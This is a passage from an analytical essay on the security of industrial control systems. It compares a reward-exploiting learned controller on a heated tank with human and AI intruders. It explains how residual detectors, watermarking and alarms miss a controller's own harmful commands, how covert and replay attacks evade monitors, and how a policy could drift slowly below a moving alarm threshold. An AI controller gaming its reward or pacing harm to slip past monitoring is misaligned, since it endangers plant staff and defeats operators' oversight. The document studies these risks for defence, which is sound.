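| Keep his foothold and communicate with it | Unexplained traffic leaving the site | It runs all the time and needs no outside contact |
| Move through the network and gain permissions | Logins between machines that seldom connect | It already commands the pump and both heaters |
| Develop and test the attack | Unusual purchases of control equipment | Its training and testing took place openly |
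| Act on the process | Altered software, or strange behaviour in the plant | It sends a command, as it does every second |

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues intruders' behaviour in industrial control systems under twelve goals, which it calls tactics. Seven concern getting in, staying in and finding their way around: initial access, persistence, privilege escalation, discovery, lateral movement, collection, and command and control. The tank's controller needs none of these. Two others, impairing process control and causing an impact, describe what happens when the controller overheats zone B, although MITRE defines both as things an adversary "is trying to" do.

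The other three are execution, evasion, and inhibiting the plant's response to a failure. MITRE defines execution as running code or manipulating functions without authorisation, which excludes a controller that uses its own outputs. A reward-exploiting controller can achieve the effect of evasion without trying to, as when zone B overheats and the trip does not act. The tank's controller cannot inhibit the trip or the float switch.

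*Webs of Deception* (Niskin, 2025) argues for watching the whole attack chain because defenders have fewer opportunities to prevent an incident once an attacker is inside the control network. The learned controller starts inside that network, so there are no earlier steps for network monitoring to catch.

The owner does have other, earlier chances to detect a problem, while the controller is being developed and tested. Assante and Lee describe an intruder's development work as especially hard to detect, because he normally does it out of sight, on stolen data. Engineers develop a learned controller in the owner's or vendor's offices, where they can read the reward, check the simulator and look at test results. At Yokkaichi, operators entered the controller's valve settings by hand for a time before it got direct control of the valves. A similar trial on the tank would reveal a reward-exploiting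 policy on the first day, provided that somebody looked at the two zone temperatures as well as their average.

### Three kinds of resource

A list of steps describes how an intruder gets his access. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, instead describe what he has once he arrives. Their system consists of a plant, a controller, a network that carries measurements and commands between them, and an anomaly detector that sits beside the controller. They place each attack in a space with three axes:

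- Model knowledge: what the adversary knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the detector.
- Disclosure resources: the measurements and commands he can read.
- Disruption resources: the measurements and commands he can alter or block, together with any physical means of disturbing the plant.

Researchers still use these axes. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) applies them to the steering of cars, for example.

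A replay attack can work without a model of the plant. The adversary records measurements while the plant runs normally, then plays them back later to hide what is happening to it, so he must be able to read and overwrite the measurement channels. Teixeira and colleagues staged one on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks. They emptied one tank while the detector received old readings from one of the sensors, and no alarm sounded. Because they replaced only one sensor's readings, they had to know which sensors the missing water would affect. An adversary can do without that knowledge only if he controls every measurement.

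A covert attack is the opposite extreme, in which the adversary knows the plant, the controller and the detector completely and can read and alter every channel. He changes the commands and removes the effects from the measurements, so the measurements reaching the controller look normal. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) adds that such an adversary may destabilise the detector's estimate of the plant without setting off its alarm.

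The learned controller is harder to classify. It scores high on the disclosure axis because it reads all four of the tank's measurements and has access to its own commands. It also has some model knowledge, in the sense that its policy reflects the simulator, but it has no information about the detector unless engineers included one in training.

The controller scores zero on the disruption axis. Teixeira and colleagues represent disruption as a difference between the signal sent from one end of the network and the signal received at the other, or as a physical disturbance of the plant. When the controller orders full power for heater B, the heater receives exactly that command. The controller therefore sits close to an eavesdropper in the attack space, who can read every signal without disrupting the system, even though the controller commands the pump and both heaters.

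Teixeira and colleagues set out to describe attacks on a control loop, and they assume that its designers built a controller that performs acceptably. Their attack space therefore measures an outsider's power to interfere with the loop, whereas the learned controller is part of the loop.

### Why the residual stays at zero

The same assumption affects how the detector works. Teixeira and colleagues call the system's behaviour nominal when there is no fault, the plant receives the commands the controller sent, and the controller receives the measurements the sensors made. This definition doesn't restrict which commands the controller sends, so an overflowing tank counts as nominal if its commands caused the overflow.

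The detector looks for departures from normal behaviour using a residual, the difference between what a model of the plant predicts from the commands sent and what the sensors report. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) explains that the residual never stays at zero for long, even in a healthy system, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. Engineers therefore set a threshold, and the alarm sounds only when the residual exceeds it.

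Suppose that demand for the tank's product is low, so the operators hold the level at 150 cm instead of the usual 200 and have lowered the float switch from 270 cm to 190. A detector checks the level once a minute. Let $y(k)$ be the reading in centimetres at minute $k$, and let $u(k)$ be the change in level over the next minute that the controller's pump setting ought to produce, given the outflow. The residual is

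$$r(k) = y(k) - \big[\,y(k-1) + u(k-1)\,\big]$$

with the threshold at 0.3 cm. For simplicity, ignore noise.

In the first case, the controller sends 0 to hold the level steady, while an intruder makes the pump add 1 cm a minute. The detector predicts 150 cm, but the sensor reads 151 cm. The 1 cm residual is more than three times the threshold, so the alarm sounds at the first check.

Suppose the controller itself raises the level from 150 cm by commanding +1 cm each minute. The detector uses each command to predict the next level, so it first predicts 151 cm. The sensor also reads 151 cm, and the residual is 0. If nothing else intervenes, the level reaches 200 cm in 50 minutes, and the residual is 0 at every check.

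The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let $h(k)$ be the true level, $a(k)$ whatever an intruder adds to the command on its way to the pump, $f(k)$ any physical disturbance such as a leak, and $b(k)$ the error in the reading, whether from a fault or from falsification. Then

$$h(k) = h(k-1) + u(k-1) + a(k-1) + f(k-1), \qquad y(k) = h(k) + b(k)$$

and substituting these into the residual gives

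$$r(k) = a(k-1) + f(k-1) + b(k) - b(k-1)$$

The command $u$ has cancelled out, so no choice of command can change the residual, which responds to interference, leaks and bad readings. The same is true in Teixeira and colleagues' general equations for a linear plant, where the error in the detector's estimate depends on the attack and the noise but not on the controller's command.

The formula also shows that a covert attack succeeds when the intruder's addition to the level and his falsification of the reading cancel each other, because the residual is again 0. But the two cases look quite different from the control room. The operators have also set an ordinary alarm at 170 cm, which uses the same level sensor as the controller.

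| Cause of the rise | Residual | Level reading | Alarm at 170 cm | Float switch at 190 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder alters the pump command only | 1 cm; alarm at the first check | Begins to rise | Detector has already sounded | Remains available |
| Covert attack by an intruder | 0 | Stays at 150 cm | Silent | Cuts the pump after 40 minutes |
| The controller's own command | 0 | Rises 1 cm a minute | Sounds after 20 minutes | Cuts the pump after 40 minutes |

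Anyone who looks at the level can see the controller's overfill, and a simple alarm catches it with 20 minutes to spare. Whether the overfill is stealthy depends on the definition. Teixeira and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the residual stays below the threshold, and the overfill would meet that definition. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* requires the output that reaches the controller to be the same as in normal operation, which rules out the overfill because the reading climbs.

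The simple alarm works only because an engineer decided in advance that 170 cm was too high. If nobody has set an alarm on the individual zone temperatures, a reward-exploiting controller can hold zone B at 95 °C without triggering anything. A residual for zone B wouldn't help, because an accurate model predicts 95 °C for the power that heater B receives.

Residuals catch some misbehaviour. When zone A's thermometer sticks at 30 °C during the warm-up, the detector's model predicts a rising temperature but the reading stays constant, so the residual should soon cross its threshold. In this case the controller goes wrong because of bad data, which residuals are good at finding, but they miss harm that originates in the policy itself.

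### Other detectors with the same assumption

Several other kinds of detector also rely on the controller's commands being legitimate. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes watermarking, in which the control system adds a little noise to its signals and checks that the noise shows up in the measurements. If the noise is missing, someone may have replaced the signals. When the controller itself overfills the tank, its commands carry the watermark and the measurements reflect it, so the check passes.

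Moving the detector to the plant's side doesn't solve the problem either. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) cites an earlier proof that no action taken only on the controller's side can reveal a covert attack, and concludes that defenders must also act on the plant's side. A detector beside the pump could compare the command that arrived with the one the controller sent. This helps against an intruder on the network between them, but not against a misbehaving controller, because its commands arrive as it sent them.

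*Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* criticizes earlier work for assuming that the controller is secure and for often running the detector on the controller itself, where a software attack could disable both. The paper is concerned with a controller that an intruder has captured. Moving the detector to a separate computer would keep it out of the intruder's control, but if it still took the controller's commands as given, it would compute the same residual of 0 during an overfill.

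A more promising kind of detector learns the plant's normal behaviour from records, so it might react to an unfamiliar state even when the physics is consistent. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) takes this approach, on the grounds that a plant's behaviour "complies with immutable laws of physics" and that deviations from a model can expose both false readings and injected commands. An overfilling tank still obeys the laws of physics, so the detector's response would depend on which levels its records contain.

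Records made after a reward-exploiting controller was installed show zone B at 95 °C every day, so a detector trained on them will learn that this is normal. Training the detector on older records avoids that problem, but it may then also flag every harmless improvement the controller makes. Yokkaichi's operators had similar trouble when the valves moved in ways they had not thought of.

A detector could also examine the commands directly. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) reports that an attack detector is more capable when its residual is based on the plant's input rather than its output. But to judge a learned controller's commands, a detector needs an independent standard for what they should have been. An ordinary PID formula could provide one for the tank's level, but the detector would then raise an alarm whenever the learned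 controller had a good reason to differ from the formula.

### Whether the controller has more access

A learned controller has access sooner than an intruder does, but not necessarily more of it. That depends on how far the intruder gets, and CCE's Phase 1 assumes that he can reach every system.

In 2017, intruders installed malware known as Triton in the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They reached it from the company's office network through its control network, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The malware gave them complete remote control of the equipment meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. Bugs in the malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant went into a safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered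 the intruders.

The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment, unsealed in 2022, which alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally. It also lists two emergency shutdowns. These are allegations, but the FBI also reports that the intruders gained control of the safety system, which is what matters for access.

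A learned controller like the tank's could not have done this, because none of the tank controller's three commands can change a trip limit and no cable runs from its network to the trip. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the intruders at the petrochemical plant reached an engineering workstation that belonged to the ordinary control system and also had a link to the safety system.

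Assante and Lee had warned two years earlier that putting safety systems on the same network as operations greatly reduces the effort an adversary needs. The FBI now recommends isolated networks for safety systems, one-way gateways for any data other applications need from these systems, and an alarm whenever the key switch on a safety controller is in the programming position. These measures restrict who can write to the safety logic, and they would constrain a learned controller as well as an intruder.

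At the tank site, an intruder at an engineering workstation could do everything the controller can. He could also raise the 170 cm alarm to 300 cm, change the limits in the distributed control system, or replace the policy with one of his own. Neither he nor the controller could reach the trip or the float switch.

The comparison would be less reassuring for an AI system with more general abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could use computers and networks, so their intended tasks did not limit what they could reach. The tank's controller outputs only three numbers, so it cannot open a network connection.

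### When an intruder takes the controller's place

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the case in which an intruder's access most resembled a learned controller's. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early variant aimed at the system that protected the plant's centrifuges from the effects of individual failures. Once the malicious code was on an industrial controller, it took complete control, and the legitimate control logic ran only when the malicious code allowed it. This put the intruders between the measurements and the valves, where an owner places a learned controller at commissioning.

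The extent of the damage they did there is uncertain. Assante and Lee present Stuxnet as a completed two-stage attack that made centrifuges destroy themselves. Langner is more cautious, because nobody has published how many controllers the malware infected and the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison of access, which depends on what the code could do.

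*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* notes that Stuxnet sent malicious commands to the equipment while it replayed a valid state to the operators' monitoring system. In the attack space, this means that Stuxnet could manipulate the measurements as well as the commands. The tank's policy cannot manipulate the measurements.

*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) presents SCADMAN, a monitor that checks whether reports from several industrial controllers are physically consistent with one another. If a single industrial controller runs the entire process, an adversary who captures it controls everything the monitor receives, so he can supply a consistent false picture and remain undetected. When several controllers share the process, he has to capture all of them to do this.

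A learned policy may run on the same device that such an intruder would capture, yet control less of it. In the tank system, other software on the device reads the level sensor, sends the reading to the operators and gives the policy a copy. The policy can misuse the pump, but the operators still see the true level. They would lose this safeguard if a designer also let the learned system clean up the readings before display, which might seem sensible.

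### Limits on authority

Passwords, permissions and network barriers determine who may send a command. They offer little protection against a learned controller, which, like a human insider, is already authorized to send commands. The equivalent safeguard for a learned controller is a limit on its authority.

Heater B, for example, draws 1.9 kW in steady operation for each degree that zone B is above the 25 °C feed, so the zone needs 66.5 kW to stay at 60 °C and 133 kW to stay at 95 °C. If engineers cap the heater at 110 kW, it can keep the zone no hotter than $25 + 110/1.9 \approx 83$ °C. A policy retrained under this cap might still exploit the reward, with zone B at 83 °C and zone A at 37 °C, but the liquid would not decompose.

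The cap is reliable only under the conditions the engineers assumed. Much of the heat leaves with the liquid, so at a lower flow the same power makes the zone hotter. If the 1.9 fell to 1.2, 110 kW would take zone B to about 117 °C. A cap of 75 kW would keep it below 88 °C even then, but the heater would have only 8.5 kW to spare above its usual load, and the tank would take much longer to warm in the morning.

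A limit on individual commands can also fail to limit their total effect. The controller that overfills the tank never commands a rise of more than 1 cm a minute, and an engineer who reviewed its commands one at a time might approve all of them. Forty commands in a row bring the level to 190 cm, where the float switch stops the rise because it responds to the level itself.

Where engineers put the limit also matters. If they cap heater B in the software of the distributed control system, the learned controller cannot bypass the cap because it has no access to that software, but an intruder at an engineering workstation could remove it in a minute. A heater that physically cannot deliver more than 75 kW would constrain them both. The software cap would count for little under CCE, which assumes an adversary who already has every password, but for an owner whose main worry is the learned controller,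 it may be the cheapest effective safeguard on the site.

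## Time: continuous action at machine speed

An intruder might spend a year reaching an engineering workstation, where he could lift the software cap on heater B in a minute. During that year, the learned controller would send the heater more than 31 million commands.

### The intruder's calendar

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the groundwork to May 2014, 575 days before the outage, when phishing emails probably gave the intruders their first way in. That start date is uncertain because the earliest email the report describes was part of a campaign against Ukraine's railway administration, and its senders may not have had the grid in mind yet. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security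 training company, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, estimates that the intruders could have spent six months or more studying the companies' systems from inside.

In about 30 minutes, the intruders struck all three companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. Engineers drove to the substations, operated them by hand and restored power in six hours. Two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. SANS and E-ISAC rate the overall effect on Ukraine's grid as low, and consider patient reconnaissance the intruders' greatest strength, more than their tools or expertise. Much of this account rests on interviews that ICS-CERT, the US government's control-system response team, held with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not independently review the technical evidence.

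Idaho National Laboratory identified 21 techniques as probable, ten of which came before the outage. Those ten would have left 48 kinds of trace, and the laboratory thinks staff had a good chance of noticing 34 of them.

A controller that made one decision a minute would have made 828,000 decisions in the same 575 days. CCE's timing and triggering fields, which record the order of an attack's actions and what sets them off, suit that half hour in December well, but for the tank's controller the trigger is just the next measurement.

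### Three meanings of machine speed

People who warn about AI acting at machine speed may mean that it reacts faster than a person, makes far more decisions, or runs all year, and each of these affects the risk differently.

Reaction time matters less in the tank than one might expect, because the liquid heats slowly. Suppose that heater B delivers 200 kW at full power and that warming zone B by one degree takes 2 kWh. The zone loses 1.9 kW for each degree above 25 °C, so after $t$ hours at full power, starting from 60 °C, its temperature is

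$$T_B(t) \approx 130 - 70\,e^{-0.95\,t}$$

which reaches 90 °C after about 35 minutes. The controller sends 2,100 commands in that time, but a person who turned the heater up by hand and walked away would get the same result just as quickly.

Defenders of an electricity grid have much less time. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the Ukrainian companies could do little once the attack had begun, even though operators at one of them could see the cursors moving on their own screens. The intruders were people working at human speed, but a breaker opens almost at once whoever operates it, so the time to respond depends at least as much on the equipment as on the actor.

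The number of decisions matters if each one has a small chance of going wrong. The tank's controller sends a command every second, but the temperatures barely change from one second to the next, so counting one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, is more sensible.

Length of exposure matters because rare conditions eventually occur. Suppose an awkward combination of cold feed, low flow and a faulty thermometer arises once in ten years on average. A controller that runs for ten years has a 63 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. If an intruder acts during a randomly chosen half hour, the chance that it arises in that half hour is about 6 in a million. However, an intruder can also wait for such a combination, or create one, instead of acting at random.

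### From decisions to accidents

Engineers can turn the number of decisions into an accident rate. Suppose that a mistaken controller has a chance of 1.9 in 10 million, at each decision, of driving the tank to a state where it needs the temperature trip. The demand rate is then

$$D = 525{,}600 \times 1.9 \times 10^{-7} \approx 0.1 \text{ a year}$$

or one demand in ten years. If the chance is 1.9 in 100,000, $D$ is about 10 a year. Both controllers would get well over 99.99 per cent of their decisions right.

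A demand causes an accident only if the trip has already failed. Some failures stay hidden. For example, the contactor that should cut the heaters might weld itself shut, and nobody would know until the next test or the next demand. Let such failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.01 a year, and let engineers test the trip every $T = 1$ year. If the trip fails at time $t$ after a test, it stays out of action for the remaining $T - t$, and the chance of at least one demand in that time is $1 - e^{-D(T-t)}$. Averaging over all the times at which it might fail gives

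$$\text{accident rate} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda\left(1 - e^{-D(T-t)}\right)dt = \frac{\lambda}{T}\left[\,T - \frac{1 - e^{-DT}}{D}\right]$$

Engineers often use a shortcut instead, multiplying $D$ by $\lambda T/2$, the average fraction of time the trip is out of action.

| | 0.1 demands a year | 10 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents a year, full formula | 0.00048 | 0.0090 |
| Average time between accidents | About 2,070 years | About 111 years |
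| Accidents a year, product rule | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Share of trip failures that end in an accident | 5% | 90% |
| Accidents a year if engineers test monthly | 0.00004 | 0.0032 |

The product rule works well for the better controller but gives more than five times the correct figure for the worse one. When a trip fails, its next test is half a year away on average. At ten demands a year, the product rule counts five accidents in that time. But the first accident would reveal that the trip had failed, and nobody would run the tank again until the trip was repaired. Accidents therefore cannot happen more often than trip failures, which occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, however bad the controller is.

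An overestimate can mislead an owner about where to spend money. Under the product rule, cutting demands from ten a year to one would make accidents ten times rarer. The full formula gives 0.0037 accidents a year at one demand, which is only about 2.4 times rarer. More frequent testing also helps less than an owner might hope. Monthly tests reduce accidents almost twelvefold for the better controller but less than threefold for the worse one, because its demands often arrive before the next test.

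The calculation assumes that trip failures and demands occur randomly at constant rates. It also assumes that every test finds every fault, that engineers repair faults immediately, and that tests take negligible time. Most important, it assumes that demands and trip failures are independent, so that a demand is no more likely when the trip has failed. An intruder who chooses when to act can violate that assumption, and so can a controller whose training included the trip.

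A fixed chance per decision is also a simplification. A trained policy usually sends the same command when it receives the same measurements, so its decisions are not independent. Half a million good decisions in calm operation are weak evidence about the first decision after a thermometer sticks. Demands may therefore come in clusters, with perhaps ten in one bad week and then none for a year. If such weeks occur about once a year and each is treated as a single demand, the accident rate falls from 0.0090 to about 0.0037.

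The two controllers are hard to tell apart in a trial run. The one that causes ten demands a year has a 38 per cent chance of causing none in 35 days, the length of the test at Yokkaichi. The reward-exploiting controller never sets off the trip, so its demand rate is zero and the formula predicts no accidents, even though the liquid in zone B is decomposing.

### What the safety standard allows designers to assume

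IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sets a minimum failure rate that designers must assume for an ordinary control system. Unless that system was itself built to the standard, they must assume that its dangerous failures place demands on a protection layer at least once every 100,000 hours. That is 0.088 demands a year, or one in a little over 11 years, so the 0.1 a year in the first case is close to the lowest rate a designer could use.

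The limit rules out claims of better than 0.1 a year, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular controller is that good. The standard was written with conventional control in mind, whose failure modes engineers have recorded for decades. An owner would need about 30 years without a demand to support the same figure for a learned controller with 95 per cent confidence from operating experience alone. The owner could combine the records of many identical controllers on similar tanks, but each retraining would arguably restart the count.

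The demand rate also changes how the standard rates the trip. Safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable. If a trip faces no more than one demand a year, its level depends on its average chance of failing when needed. For the tank's trip this is $\lambda T/2 = 0.005$, which is within level 2. Above one demand a year, the level depends on how often the trip fails dangerously per hour. The same trip has about 1.1 such failures per million hours, which puts it in level 1. Replacing PID loops with a learned controller could therefore lower the trip's rating even if the trip itself stays the same.

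### Slow harm

The harm discussed so far comes from a single bad episode. A controller that runs for years can also cause harm too gradually for it to look like a distinct event.

Wear is the simplest case. Suppose a relay sets heater B's power by switching it on and off, and is rated for a million operations. A PID loop that switches it every ten minutes would take 19 years to reach that number. The learned controller's reward has no term for switching, so a policy that switches every ten seconds to hold the temperature slightly steadier scores better. Under that policy, the relay would reach a million operations in 116 days.

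A worn relay can weld shut, which would leave heater B at full power. The controller would detect the rise in average temperature and turn off heater A. Zone A would cool towards 25 °C while zone B heated towards 130 °C. The average would level off just below 78 °C, so the trip, which acts at 80 °C, would never cut the heaters. Zone B would pass 90 °C in about 35 minutes, even though every command the controller had sent by then would have been sensible.

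Koelemij thinks a manipulated AI system could use up a safety margin through small, plausible steps, such as gradual setpoint changes, delayed maintenance and altered alarm priorities. He is writing about attacks, but a controller that keeps adjusting itself in service can erode the margin in the same way without an attacker.

Suppose the tank's controller updates its policy every night and engineers allow only small changes. Each update cools zone A by 0.1 °C and warms zone B by the same amount, because zone B has better insulation. The average stays at 60 °C, and each change saves 0.02 kW. An engineer reviewing any one update would find a slightly better score and no visible drawback. After 300 nights, zone B is at 90 °C and the total saving is 6 kW.

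Whether anyone notices the drift depends on what they compare the temperature with. Suppose that, to avoid nuisance alarms as the seasons change, the operators set an alarm to sound when zone B is more than 3 °C above its average for the past 30 days. That average rises with the drift and lags it by only 15.5 days, so the difference never exceeds 1.55 °C and the alarm never sounds. A fixed alarm at 70 °C would sound after 100 days. This controller stays below the moving threshold by accident, but a deliberately misaligned one might choose a pace that does so.

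Intruders have also done slow harm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, sabotage software whose core components date from 2005. It altered the results of engineering simulations, so engineers got wrong answers without any sign of a fault. But unlike a learned controller, an intruder who works slowly has to stay hidden for as long as the harm takes.

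### When the intruder is also a machine

The contrast between a patient human intruder and a fast automatic controller is less clear than it was in 2015, because AI systems can now carry out much of an intrusion themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much they can do using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for two of them. The Last Ones simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The other range, Cooling Tower, is closer to the tank, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed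 to complete it, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks. GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending either network, and the models began with access already gained.

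AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. In December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run.

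The 15 hours and Ukraine's 575 days are not directly comparable. Zero Energy is a small office network with no security staff and no industrial equipment. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

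The fastest result on industrial equipment comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested AI models on an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant's network, with real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to wait for a person's approval before anything moved, so the test is weak evidence of how well one would handle a live process on its own. Booz Allen also sells security services, and its test was not independent.

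Another vendor, the security company Frenos, reported results for planning only. It found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacks on industrial systems in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos said the study did not show that AI could pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

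Outside the laboratory, most evidence on industrial plants concerns people using AI as a tool. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* covers a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies about attacks on industrial controllers in energy, water and agriculture. The agencies say AI has greatly reduced the expertise and time such attackers need. In the six months before Booz Allen's test became public, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on their own but did not attack any industrial equipment.

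On this evidence, reaction time no longer separates an intruder from a learned controller, because an intruder's software can react just as quickly. The number of decisions separates them less than it used to, because an AI-run intruder can try thousands of things in a night. Preparation time still separates them, but also by less than before. CCE's tripwires are most likely to work when an intruder spends months collecting what he needs. If he needs only a night, there may be nobody on shift to respond when a tripwire goes off.

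A learned controller and an intruder still differ in how long they control the equipment. The intruders in Ukraine may have been inside the companies' networks for over a year, but they operated the breakers for less than an hour. An AI-run intruder could in principle control a plant for longer, but it would have to go unnoticed, whereas the tank's controller commands the heaters every second with the owner's approval.

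Continuous operation makes harm by chance more likely. Suppose an intruder took over the tank for half an hour and his commands were only as bad as those of the worse controller, each with a 1.9 in 100,000 chance of causing a demand on the trip. His thirty decisions would cause a demand in about one attack in 1,750, so to do damage in that time he would have to aim for it. At the same error rate, the controller causes ten demands a year without aiming for any of them, because it runs all year.

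## Knowledge of the plant and harmful states an intruder would not find

An intruder with half an hour at the controls needs to know which commands will do damage, and he does not learn this by breaking into the network or even by taking over the valves.

### Controlling the signals and controlling the process

In *Rocking the pocket book*, Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) attacked a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. The simulation has 26 settings that a controller can change, 43 measurements and 246 internal states. Their attacker could directly command the valves around the reactor, and tried to reduce production for as long as possible without setting off an alarm. They warn that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system". In their view, someone who blindly overheats a tank will probably only trigger the emergency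 shutdown and open the relief valves.

The plant's physics was the first difficulty. The plant recycles material and recovers heat, so a change at one valve affects distant equipment. Moving some valves even slightly took the process to its limits within minutes or hours. Some changes made the plant unstable, and others raised production instead of lowering it. The documents weren't fully reliable either, since one valve controlled a different pressure from the one listed.

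The attacker also had trouble telling how well an attack was working, because no instrument analyses what leaves the reactor. A falling temperature showed that the reaction had slowed, which Krotofil and colleagues call a technician's answer. To choose between attacks, they needed an engineer's answer, a figure for the lost production. They found no way to get that figure from the plant's instruments in time, so they took it from the simulator's code. In one run, the loss was about 11,500 dollars in 24 hours.

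An intruder would also have to learn how the plant responds over time. No diagram shows exactly how long a disturbance takes to travel down a pipe, so the intruder would have to make small changes to the running process and watch what happens. Krotofil and colleagues call this "a great chance for the defenders to notice the attackers".

He can avoid that risk by only listening, although it may expose him later. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse an attacker who can read every measurement and command but starts without knowing how the plant behaves. The plant follows

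$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + u_k + w_k$$

where $x_k$ is its state, $u_k$ the controller's command and $w_k$ random noise. The attacker eavesdrops for a while and forms an estimate $\hat{A}$ of the matrix $A$. He then sends his own commands to the plant and feeds the controller false readings $v_k$, which he computes from $\hat{A}$. A defender who knows $A$ can check the residual:

$$v_{k+1} - A v_k - u_k = \tilde{w}_k + (\hat{A} - A)\,v_k$$

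Here $\tilde{w}_k$ is noise that the attacker adds to make the readings look natural. If his estimate is perfect, only the noise remains and no test can reveal him. Otherwise the last term eventually reveals him. Rangi and colleagues prove that to stay hidden for a time $D$, he must first listen for at least on the order of $D/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means that the defender requires more certainty. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the required listening time therefore grows in proportion to the time he wants to stay hidden. The proof covers linear plants and assumes that the defender's model is exact.

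The tank's learned controller doesn't face this test, because it sends no false readings.

### Training as a search

A learned controller gets its model knowledge from training, which searches through possible sequences of commands over many rounds of trial and error. At every step, the reward provides a numerical measure of how well the attempt worked, which Krotofil and colleagues' attacker lacked.

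The search can cover 19 years of the tank's operation in ten million one-minute decisions, which a fast simulator might run in a few days. No operator, let alone an intruder, has 19 years of experience with deliberately unusual settings.

Some controllers also search for better settings while they run. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane tested one on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. Every five minutes, the controller typically compared about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and predicted the energy use of each (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). It usually chose the one with the best prediction, but 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising one whose effect was less certain. An intruder who experimented like this on a live plant would risk exposure, whereas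 the buildings' operators had switched the controller on themselves.

Unless the engineers have ruled out a dangerous state in advance, the search avoids it only if it lowers the score.

### Two zones and one average

Suppose the tank's owner starts making a second product, which needs an average temperature of 80 °C and decomposes at 95 °C. The engineers raise the trip's average-temperature limit from 80 °C to 90 °C, change the target in the reward and retrain the controller. Holding zone B at 80 °C takes 104.5 kW. They cap heater B at 142.5 kW, which leaves some spare power for warming the tank in the morning.

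If the policy makes zone B $x$ degrees hotter than 80 °C and zone A $x$ degrees cooler, the average does not change, and the heaters draw

$$P = 2.1\,(55 - x) + 1.9\,(55 + x) = 220 - 0.2x \ \text{kW}$$

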